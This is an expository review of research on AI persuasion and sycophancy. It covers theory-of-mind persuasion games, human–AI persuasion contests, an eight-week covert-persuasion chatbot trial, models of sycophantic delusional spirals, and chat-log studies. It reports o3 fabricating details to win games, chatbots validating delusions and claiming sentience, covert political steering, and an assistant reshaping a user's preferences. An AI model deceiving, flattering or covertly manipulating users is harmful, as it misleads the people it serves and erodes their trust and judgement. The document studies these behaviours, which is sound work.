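In the first version with human listeners, listeners received a set of values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. When the listener's state was hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). When o3 could see the listener's state, its lead was statistically significant. In the hidden condition, o3 asked about the listener's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game, so it was persuading people while learning very little about them.

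Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading the same conversations. When states were hidden, the bot would have agreed with the persuader in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

One reason for the difference is that people cooperate. They volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which proposal would do most for the environment. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. Judged by their assigned values and the full facts, people chose at least as well as the bot in almost every game, and better in 19% of games.

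In the last version, listeners kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. A persuader could now win by changing what the listener cared about. This version is the most realistic, but its results are the least reliable. The researchers excluded every game in which the listener's first choice didn't fit their survey answers, which left only 18 games for o3 with states shown and 23 with states hidden. The 94% in the table is 17 of those 18 games. o3's six-point lead with states hidden was not significant, but it became significant when the researchers included the excluded games.

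In this version, o3 invented details in some of the conversations where it succeeded. The game's ocean energy scenario specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers energy production, marine health and local income. In one conversation, o3 told the listener that its preferred proposal would spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral, and that the turbines would kill fewer than 0.01% of local fish and birds each year. The listener asked several sceptical questions, got a specific answer to each and chose that proposal.

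Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They say people can use a causal model of another mind when they have to, whereas o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies that tend to work in them. People mostly seem to persuade without the causal model too. When the target was a person rather than the bot, human persuaders asked far fewer questions and won games they would not have won under the bot's rules.

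The researchers concede that the scores don't establish how o3 works. It may be poor at planning several steps ahead, or at keeping track of what it doesn't yet know. A bot that volunteers nothing may put language models at a disadvantage, because these models learn mostly from cooperative conversations. GPT-4o may also have misread some messages. On a sample of 74, it agreed with a human rater 89% of the time about disclosures and 95% of the time about questions.

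The results also fit a narrower description, that o3 could use information about the bot's mind but failed to get it. When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it found the right facts about three times as often as people did. The variations with o1-preview also suggest that the difficulty was in getting the information. Listeners who volunteer their views remove this obstacle, but that can't fully explain o3's success with people, because well-chosen facts would have persuaded the bot too.

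### Later models and other tests

GPT-5, which is newer than o3, does well on a related task that involves no persuasion. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and people between rooms. To make one character believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, for example, a model can send her out of the room before moving the clock. Some goals were second-order, such as making Liam believe that Ava believes something.

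GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, because producing a false belief requires controlling what the character doesn't see.

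Slater and colleagues also gave the models a question-and-answer version, in which they read a story and said what each character believed. Most of the stronger models did much worse when they had to cause the beliefs than when they only had to identify them. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth of its odds in the question-and-answer version. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, so the gap between predicting beliefs and planning to change them may be closing.

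This result doesn't overturn the one from MindGames. The characters do nothing unless the model moves them, and their beliefs follow from what they have seen, so the model can work out every belief without asking anyone. This makes the task more like the MindGames condition with states shown, where o3 was already better than people.

Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, built a harder test called SocialMindChange. It has 1,200 stories, each with four characters and five connected scenes. One character tries to guide another towards a better state of mind, such as feeling more hopeful, without upsetting the rest of the group. The model answers multiple-choice questions rather than writing that character's lines. The questions cover what the character should say next, how everyone's mental state will change as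 a result, why the remark works, and which plan for all five scenes would lead to the desired ending.

People got 76.6% of the questions right. The nine models averaged 22.4%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%. The table lists scores for questions about the next remark separately and gives ranges for questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions.

| | Choosing the next remark | Predicting, explaining and planning changes |
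|---|---|---|
| People | 73–86% | 75–79% |
| GPT-4o | 62–77% | 33–41% |
| Average of nine models | 30–36% | 17–20% |

GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at choosing a remark but far worse at predicting its effect, so it could make a sensible choice without a good transition model. Liang and Nakamura also checked whether GPT-4o understood the steps leading up to each prediction. It got both the steps and the prediction right only 9–10% of the time. In another 14–22% of cases, it predicted the change correctly despite misreading the situation that led to it.

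Longer stories were harder, especially in the middle. With seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered 46% of the questions about the change from the first scene to the second, but only 21% of those about the change from the third to the fourth. Removing the later scenes raised the second figure to 35%. Adding characters also lowered GPT-4o's overall score, which fell to 37.5% with six characters.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller now. All the models were already old when the test came out, and none was a reasoning model like o3. DeepSeek-V2 scored only 4.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so its score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The human figure also comes from only five graduate students, who answered a fifth of the questions. A language model wrote the characters' changing mental states and human annotators checked them, so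 the correct answers describe what would plausibly happen in a story, not how a real listener's mind changed.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compares language models' predictions with changes in people's beliefs after conversations with manipulative chatbots. A Gemini model's predictions matched the actual changes somewhat, with a correlation of 0.41. But the models' typical error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. Predicting the average change for everybody would have given about the same error, because people's changes varied by about 22 points.

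Telling the models more about each person didn't reliably help. Adding demographic details and personality scores changed Gemini's correlation only from 0.409 to 0.410. GPT-4o already tended to underestimate how far people would move, and the extra details made this slightly worse. An AI that used such predictions to choose its remarks would often be wrong about the person it was talking to.

### Persuading by quantity

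AI has become very persuasive despite these weaknesses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, talked with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

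The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations. The figures below are in percentage points of agreement.

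| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

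When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and people. This is strong evidence that quantity matters, but comparing groups can't establish that adding claims to a conversation makes it more persuasive. The slowed-down AI, for example, also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, which could also have affected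 how persuasive it was.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Another possibility is that a speaker who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to this listener, without having to know which one it is. Making many claims could then partly replace estimating the listener's state of mind. This would fail against the MindGames bot, where two of the nine facts lose the game, but a person can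 usually ignore an argument they don't care about.

How much a model says doesn't fully explain its persuasive success, though. In the MindGames version with assigned values, o3 kept its lead after Moore and colleagues adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed, and longer messages were associated with less success. Quantity had little chance to matter in that game, since there were only nine facts to disclose and o3's messages averaged about 40 words.

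There is less evidence on personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to provide information, and didn't compare this with an AI told to adapt to each listener. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The last MindGames experiment comes closest to a direct test. In it, o3 won 94% of games when it knew the listener's views and 43% when it didn't. This suggests that knowing the listener can help a great deal, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers restored the excluded games.

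AI was also better at changing what people did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Because these effects came from single conversations, we can't tell from them whether an AI that talks to the same person every day could maintain or build on the change.

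### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated influence in ordinary use. They built a chatbot service like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the existing views of 1,422 people on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The others used an ordinary chatbot over the same period, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

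The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments' effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point and the conversation's to about 21.

The covert treatment was lighter than "eight weeks of persuasion" suggests. People in that group averaged about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them, or about two per person. It sometimes hedged, so the average person had just 1.2 conversations in which it clearly argued the assigned side. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the topic.

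The researchers had expected almost everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, they added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home page. The subject was already a favourable choice because it connects to jobs, money and the effects of AI. Only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, and 0.3% were about immigration.

The effect was small only partly because covert arguments were rare. Among people who encountered at least one covert argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their attitudes didn't change more. The passages naming basic income were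 also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The models could persuade people. In a separate experiment before launch, one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. A covert instruction also had a clear effect when something else brought the listener to the topic. In a pilot, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to people whose chatbot gave a balanced account, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

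One interpretation of this experiment is that covert influence over a long period is weak because of limits that would affect any system. A chatbot can't keep raising a subject without becoming conspicuous, and people don't often give it a natural opening. Even this restrained version left the people who received it slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A bolder version would presumably have persuaded more people and put more of them off.

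The other interpretation is that nobody has yet tested a system built to plan around changes in a listener's mind. The covert chatbot used a fixed prompt. The researchers optimised its wording automatically, but they selected for prompts that raised the subject often, naturally and equally for both sides, not for prompts that changed minds. The chatbot had instructions to add one or two sentences supporting its side when an opening came up, at most once per conversation. It had no instructions to estimate what the person believed, predict how they would respond or check whether an earlier remark had worked. The only information it used about the person's opinion was which side they had started on.

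This chatbot waited for an opening to bring up basic income. It had no reason to prepare the listener first, as the joke-telling machine might by starting with a mild joke. A system that planned further ahead might have spent several conversations on a person's worries about losing their job before it mentioned basic income, or learned that one person cared about fairness and another about cost. Those early remarks wouldn't need to name the policy, so the system would have had many more openings than the covert chatbot did.

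That is possible but speculative, because the same planner would need a transition model accurate enough to predict several conversations ahead, and the models in *The Hidden Puppet Master* could barely predict the effect of one. SocialMindChange suggests that older models, at least, have a similar weakness over a series of scenes.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about a company that quietly adds a political instruction to its chatbot, which is what Velez and colleagues designed it to study. It is much weaker evidence about a system trained to change its users over months. The researchers note that further training can make models more persuasive than a prompt does, and that a determined company might achieve more than they did. A test of such a system would have to use each listener's reactions to shape what the chatbot said next. The researchers surveyed participants' views of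 basic income nearly every week, but used the answers only to measure the chatbot's effect.

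## How repeated agreement can strengthen a false belief

An AI can also change a listener a lot without planning beyond its next reply. Suppose a listener says she suspects that the flu vaccine is dangerous, and the AI replies with whatever best supports her suspicion. She becomes slightly more suspicious and more likely to bring it up again, and the AI supports her again. She may end up certain, though neither she nor the AI planned it. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the listener at the expense of accuracy. Chatbots acquire it partly from training that rewards answers people like.

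Interest in this loop comes from reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs over long chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases.

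Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' habits and people's own biases reinforce each other in conversation. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a listener without such biases, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, can still end up deluded.

### One round of the model

The listener in the model wants to know whether the vaccine is dangerous or safe. It is safe, but she doesn't know that, and the bot needn't know it either. Each round has four steps:

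1. The listener states an opinion. She picks it at random in line with her belief, so if she thinks the vaccine is 60% likely to be dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Because the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If the vaccine were dangerous, it would be the other way round.
3. The bot chooses a reply that reports one of the facts, truthfully or not.
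4. The listener updates her belief, and the next round starts from there.

The bot has two ways of choosing its reply. Under the *impartial* strategy, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. Under the *sycophantic* strategy, it gives the reply that will most increase the listener's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the reply is true. Suppose one fact is that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is that a child had a severe allergic reaction. If the listener has just said that the vaccine worries her, a sycophantic bot will mention the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link.

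The *rate of sycophancy*, π, is the probability that the bot uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% in leading models as a rough guide to realistic values.

The sycophantic bot plans only one round ahead. If the listener says in the next round that the vaccine is probably safe, the bot will support that opinion instead.

### Twelve confirmations

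The listener's belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the vaccine is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. At first, she assumes the bot is impartial. A fact pointing to danger has probability 3/5 if the vaccine is dangerous and 2/5 if it is safe, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. A fact pointing to safety divides them by 1.5.

If she starts at 50%, her odds are 1. Eleven net confirmations (eleven more replies for danger than for safety) raise them to about 86, a probability of 98.9%, and a twelfth raises them to about 130, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the listener becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief, since by then she might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

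How likely she is to get there depends on how the bot's replies follow her opinions. Let p be her belief that the vaccine is dangerous, and let π be 0.8. The probability that the next reply supports danger is then:

0.8 × p + 0.2 × 0.4

The first term covers sycophantic replies, which always match the opinion she states. The second covers impartial ones, which point to danger 40% of the time. The table compares this bot with two others. One is always impartial, and the other makes random errors, reporting something at random in 80% of rounds regardless of her opinion.

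| Net confirmations so far | Belief in danger | Impartial bot supports it next | Random-error bot supports it next | Sycophantic bot supports it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 48% | 70% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 48% | 82% |

While the listener is undecided, the sycophantic bot is no more misleading than the random one. Once she leans towards danger, only the sycophantic bot's replies lean further the same way. At this rate of sycophancy, when her confidence in the false belief passes 52.5%, the next reply is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. With π at 0.5, this tipping point is 60%. If π is below about 0.17, there is no tipping point, although sycophancy still makes an unlucky run of replies more likely. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the model mathematically and also finds a threshold,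 beyond which sycophantic feedback leaves two stable opinions, one of them delusional.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. With an impartial bot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. The odds above imply that fewer than 8 listeners in 1,000 would reach 99% confidence in the false belief by bad luck. The rate rose with π and was significantly higher even at 0.1. With a completely sycophantic bot (π = 1), half the listeners spiralled, because the replies didn't depend on the truth and the outcome followed from whichever opinion the listener happened to state early on. The other half became just as sure of the true belief, but their confidence was equally unjustified.

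The random-error bot also caused some spirals, since its errors weakened the evidence for safety. But the sycophantic bot caused significantly more at every value of π above zero. Both bots say false things, so this comparison isolates the effect of tailoring the falsehoods to what the listener has just said.

### A bot that tells only the truth

Spirals became less common in a version of the model where the sycophantic bot cannot make things up. It can report only one of the two facts it has found, but it still chooses the one that best supports the listener's belief. The rate of spirals therefore still rose with π, and it was significantly higher than the impartial bot's even when π was only 0.1.

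When the listener says that the vaccine is dangerous, the bot can truthfully support her unless both facts point to safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. So it supports her in 64% of cases, while an impartial bot would do so in 40%. When she says that the vaccine is safe, the bot has to mention a danger only if both facts point to danger, which happens 16% of the time.

She goes wrong because she treats each fact as if the bot had picked it at random. If she knew that it always looked for a supporting fact, she would multiply her odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, after a reply that supported danger. She would divide them by 2.25 after a reply that contradicted her, because it would mean that both facts pointed to safety. Instead, she multiplies or divides by 1.5, giving too much weight to agreement and too little to disagreement.

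The simulated bot had only two facts to choose from, a limit that Chandra and colleagues describe as a convenience. With ten facts and the same probabilities, it could truthfully support a listener's false opinion 99% of the time. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about vaccines, so an accuracy requirement might protect its listeners less than it does in the simulation.

### A listener who has been warned

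Chandra and colleagues also modelled a listener who knows the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. She starts with every value of π equally likely and revises her estimate of π along with her belief about the vaccine. If the bot can make things up, its first confirmation multiplies her odds by only about 1.14, because she knows it might have agreed with her anyway.

The warning made spirals much rarer at every value of π, but for values from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. When a bot keeps agreeing with a listener, it may be sycophantic or she may be right, and a moderately sycophantic bot doesn't give her enough evidence to tell which. Past 0.6, spirals became less common again because the bot agreed so often that the listener usually worked out it was unreliable, and her confidence stayed near 50%.

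Combining both remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. With a truthful bot and a warned listener, spirals became more common as π rose, and were significantly more common than at baseline once π reached 0.2. The truthful bot caused more spirals among warned listeners than the bot that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically. Even a completely sycophantic bot that can report only facts has to contradict a mistaken listener 36% of the time, so it looks more honest than it is.

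Real people have reacted to sycophancy in less orderly ways. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiralling. So did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery with his chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others decided they liked it.

### What the model leaves out

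The simulated listener starts at 50%, but hardly anyone starts out giving even odds to living in a false universe. A listener who starts at 1% needs 23 net confirmations to reach 99%. She would also state the false belief only about once in a hundred rounds, and the sycophantic bot would support the sensible opinion in the other rounds. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals without changing the pattern. The model therefore explains how an open question turns into false certainty better than it explains how a bizarre idea first takes hold.

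Every reply in the model also brings new, independent evidence. Real chatbots often repeat a point in different words, and a careful listener wouldn't count it twice. The simulated listener never talks to a friend, sees a doctor or reads a newspaper, any of which could break the loop.

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling into a false belief. This limit applies to people who treat the bot's replies as evidence, but a stubborn person who ignored the replies would be safer than the ideal reasoner. The model shows that, under its assumptions, agreement can be enough to produce a spiral. Estimating how often this happens to people requires evidence from people.

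### Testing the loop on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a similar mathematical argument before testing the effect of selective truth on 557 people. Suppose a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the listener currently favours, and she treats them as samples from the world. The average belief in each hypothesis across many such listeners does not change, but each listener becomes more and more confident in a hypothesis she chose on little evidence. If a group's average belief in a false idea starts at 70%, it stays there while more and more members become nearly certain that the idea is true or that it is false.

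In the experiment, participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one might offer 2, 8, 14, both of which fit the real rule.

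| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples discovered the rule about five times as often. Most of them still didn't find the rule, but they lost confidence in their wrong answers.

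The difference in discovery rates between people who saw confirming examples and those who saw disconfirming ones could be due to chance. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones, so dropouts may have affected the confidence figures. The task took about five minutes, and nobody had any stake in the answer. A false belief about oneself or one's family could be harder to correct, or easier to strengthen through flattery.

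Feedback loops can also run through training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people first judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. They called 53% of the sets "more sad" when the true figure was 50%. An algorithm trained on their answers called 65% of new sets "more sad". Because the answers were noisy, the algorithm could improve its predictions by relying on the slight bias in them.

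A new group then worked with this algorithm. They judged each set before seeing the algorithm's answer, and the share they called sad rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who worked with human partners showed no such rise. When participants believed the algorithm was another person, the share still rose, but only to 55.3%.

The researchers found the same thing with a different task, in which people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

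These experiments are good evidence that repeated exposure to an AI's answers can change how people judge later cases. They don't test the other half of the sycophantic loop, because the algorithms didn't adjust their answers to each person. In the face experiment, the algorithm learned its bias from one group of people and then influenced a different group when it disagreed with them.

A longer trial that did use a sycophantic chatbot didn't find that participants grew more certain. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The researchers asked those with a chatbot to discuss personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and chose situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending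 a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. But their sense that the chatbot understood them grew. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent about as much time with other people.

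This result counts against the idea that a few weeks of flattery makes most people steadily more sure of themselves. It is a weaker test of the spiral in the model, which requires the same belief to come up repeatedly. Participants chose from 16 topics, and the chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended, so few beliefs would have received twelve net confirmations.

### Conversations that went wrong

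The best evidence on conversations that kept returning to the same belief is a set of chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, many of them from the Human Line Project. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. About half the people had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. One person first used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

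The researchers wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to label the logs.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot sums up what the user said to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
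| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy. The definition was broad and included summing up what somebody had said, which a good counsellor also does. The share of messages that attached grand significance to the user's ideas is more informative. In a typical pattern, the chatbot rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and told them it had major implications. This goes further than the simulated bot, which only supports an opinion the listener already holds.

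After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations tended to continue for more than twice as many messages as they did after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such talk could promote heavy use or result from it. Someone already attached to a chatbot will probably write more romantic messages and stay longer.

The sample can't show how common spirals are, or whether sycophancy caused these. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily without harm. If the chatbots were just as sycophantic with those people, sycophancy alone wouldn't explain who became deluded. The labels are also imperfect. They matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time in a test sample.

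*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 people, collected largely through the same group, to study how the person and the chatbot influenced each other. Its statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier message adds some influence, which then fades. A version in which the chatbot could influence the person fitted the logs much better than one in which only the person could influence the chatbot.

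The table gives the model's estimates. Strength and average influence are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message to lose half its influence.

| Direction of influence | Strength | Half-life | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
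| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A person's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

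The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't stick to what it said earlier, because its replies depend only on the listener's latest opinion and the latest facts. A listener who voices a doubt in this model has a good chance of hearing something that supports it. A chatbot that does stick to what it said earlier may argue her out of the doubt, so the model could underestimate how hard it is to leave a spiral once it has started.

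Mehta and colleagues caution that if a chatbot's messages help predict a person's later ones, that is evidence of influence, but something outside the logs could cause both. For example, poor sleep might be making a person more deluded, and the chatbot might respond to changes in their writing before they state the belief outright. An experiment could settle the question only by trying to make people deluded, which would be unethical.

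*AI Psychosis* (2026) also reports that delusion-related language can increase over long conversations with AI. The increase was stronger for themes that involve interpreting events, such as judging threats or seeking reassurance, than for descriptions of experiences. This is roughly what we would expect from the sycophantic loop, since an ambiguous event can almost always be interpreted in another way.

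### How common the pattern is

To estimate how often conversations like these occur in ordinary use, researchers need a sample that doesn't rely on people volunteering because they were harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models screened and labelled the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading users' private messages.

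One label, "reality distortion potential", meant that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. The potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would amount to 76,000 severe cases daily.

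In 7,200 conversations where this potential was moderate or severe, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group, users asked about being watched, with questions such as "am I crazy?", and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversations went on.

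This looks like the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model, except that their bot gives the listener facts and "CONFIRMED" adds none. An ideal reasoner who knew the bot would say it regardless would learn nothing from it. People who are persuaded by it must be treating the agreement itself as evidence, or responding to something other than evidence, such as the comfort of being believed.

The data can't distinguish these explanations, or show how many users would have reached the same beliefs without Claude. Each label is based on a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't see what a user believed before it or did afterwards. A user who asks for confirmation of a conspiracy may already be convinced of it. The rate of 0.048% could also be too low, because people who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to say so.

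In separate data from users who rated Claude's replies, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A listener who has come to believe that she is under surveillance will probably rate a chatbot highly if it agreed with her.

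## Whose preferences count when the AI changes them

"Do what the listener wants" is an ambiguous instruction for an AI whose words change what the listener wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, so the assistant must go against either her earlier request or her new one.

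The problem is worse if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of the assistant, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### Preferences that change during the conversation

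Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has five components:

situations S, mental states Θ, actions A, transition T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), rewards R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here θ (theta) stands for the listener's mental state, which was s in the POMDP, and s now stands for the situation outside their head. θ covers anything that affects how the listener would rate what the AI does, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition predicts how both s and θ will change after an action. Each θ has its own reward function, which gives the ratings of a listener in that state. A listener in one state can rate actions that the AI would take when they are in another, as a sober person can have a view on whether a friend should pour them another drink once they are drunk.

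Carroll and colleagues define these ratings as whatever the best available method for learning preferences would produce for the listener in state θ. The ratings therefore include the effects of moods, temptations and mistakes. The researchers doubt that anyone could recover a single "true" set of preferences free of these effects, and they think one may not exist.

The model also assumes that the AI knows the listener's mental state, how that state changes and what every rating would be. No real system knows this, but the assumption strengthens the argument because the problem remains even with this knowledge.

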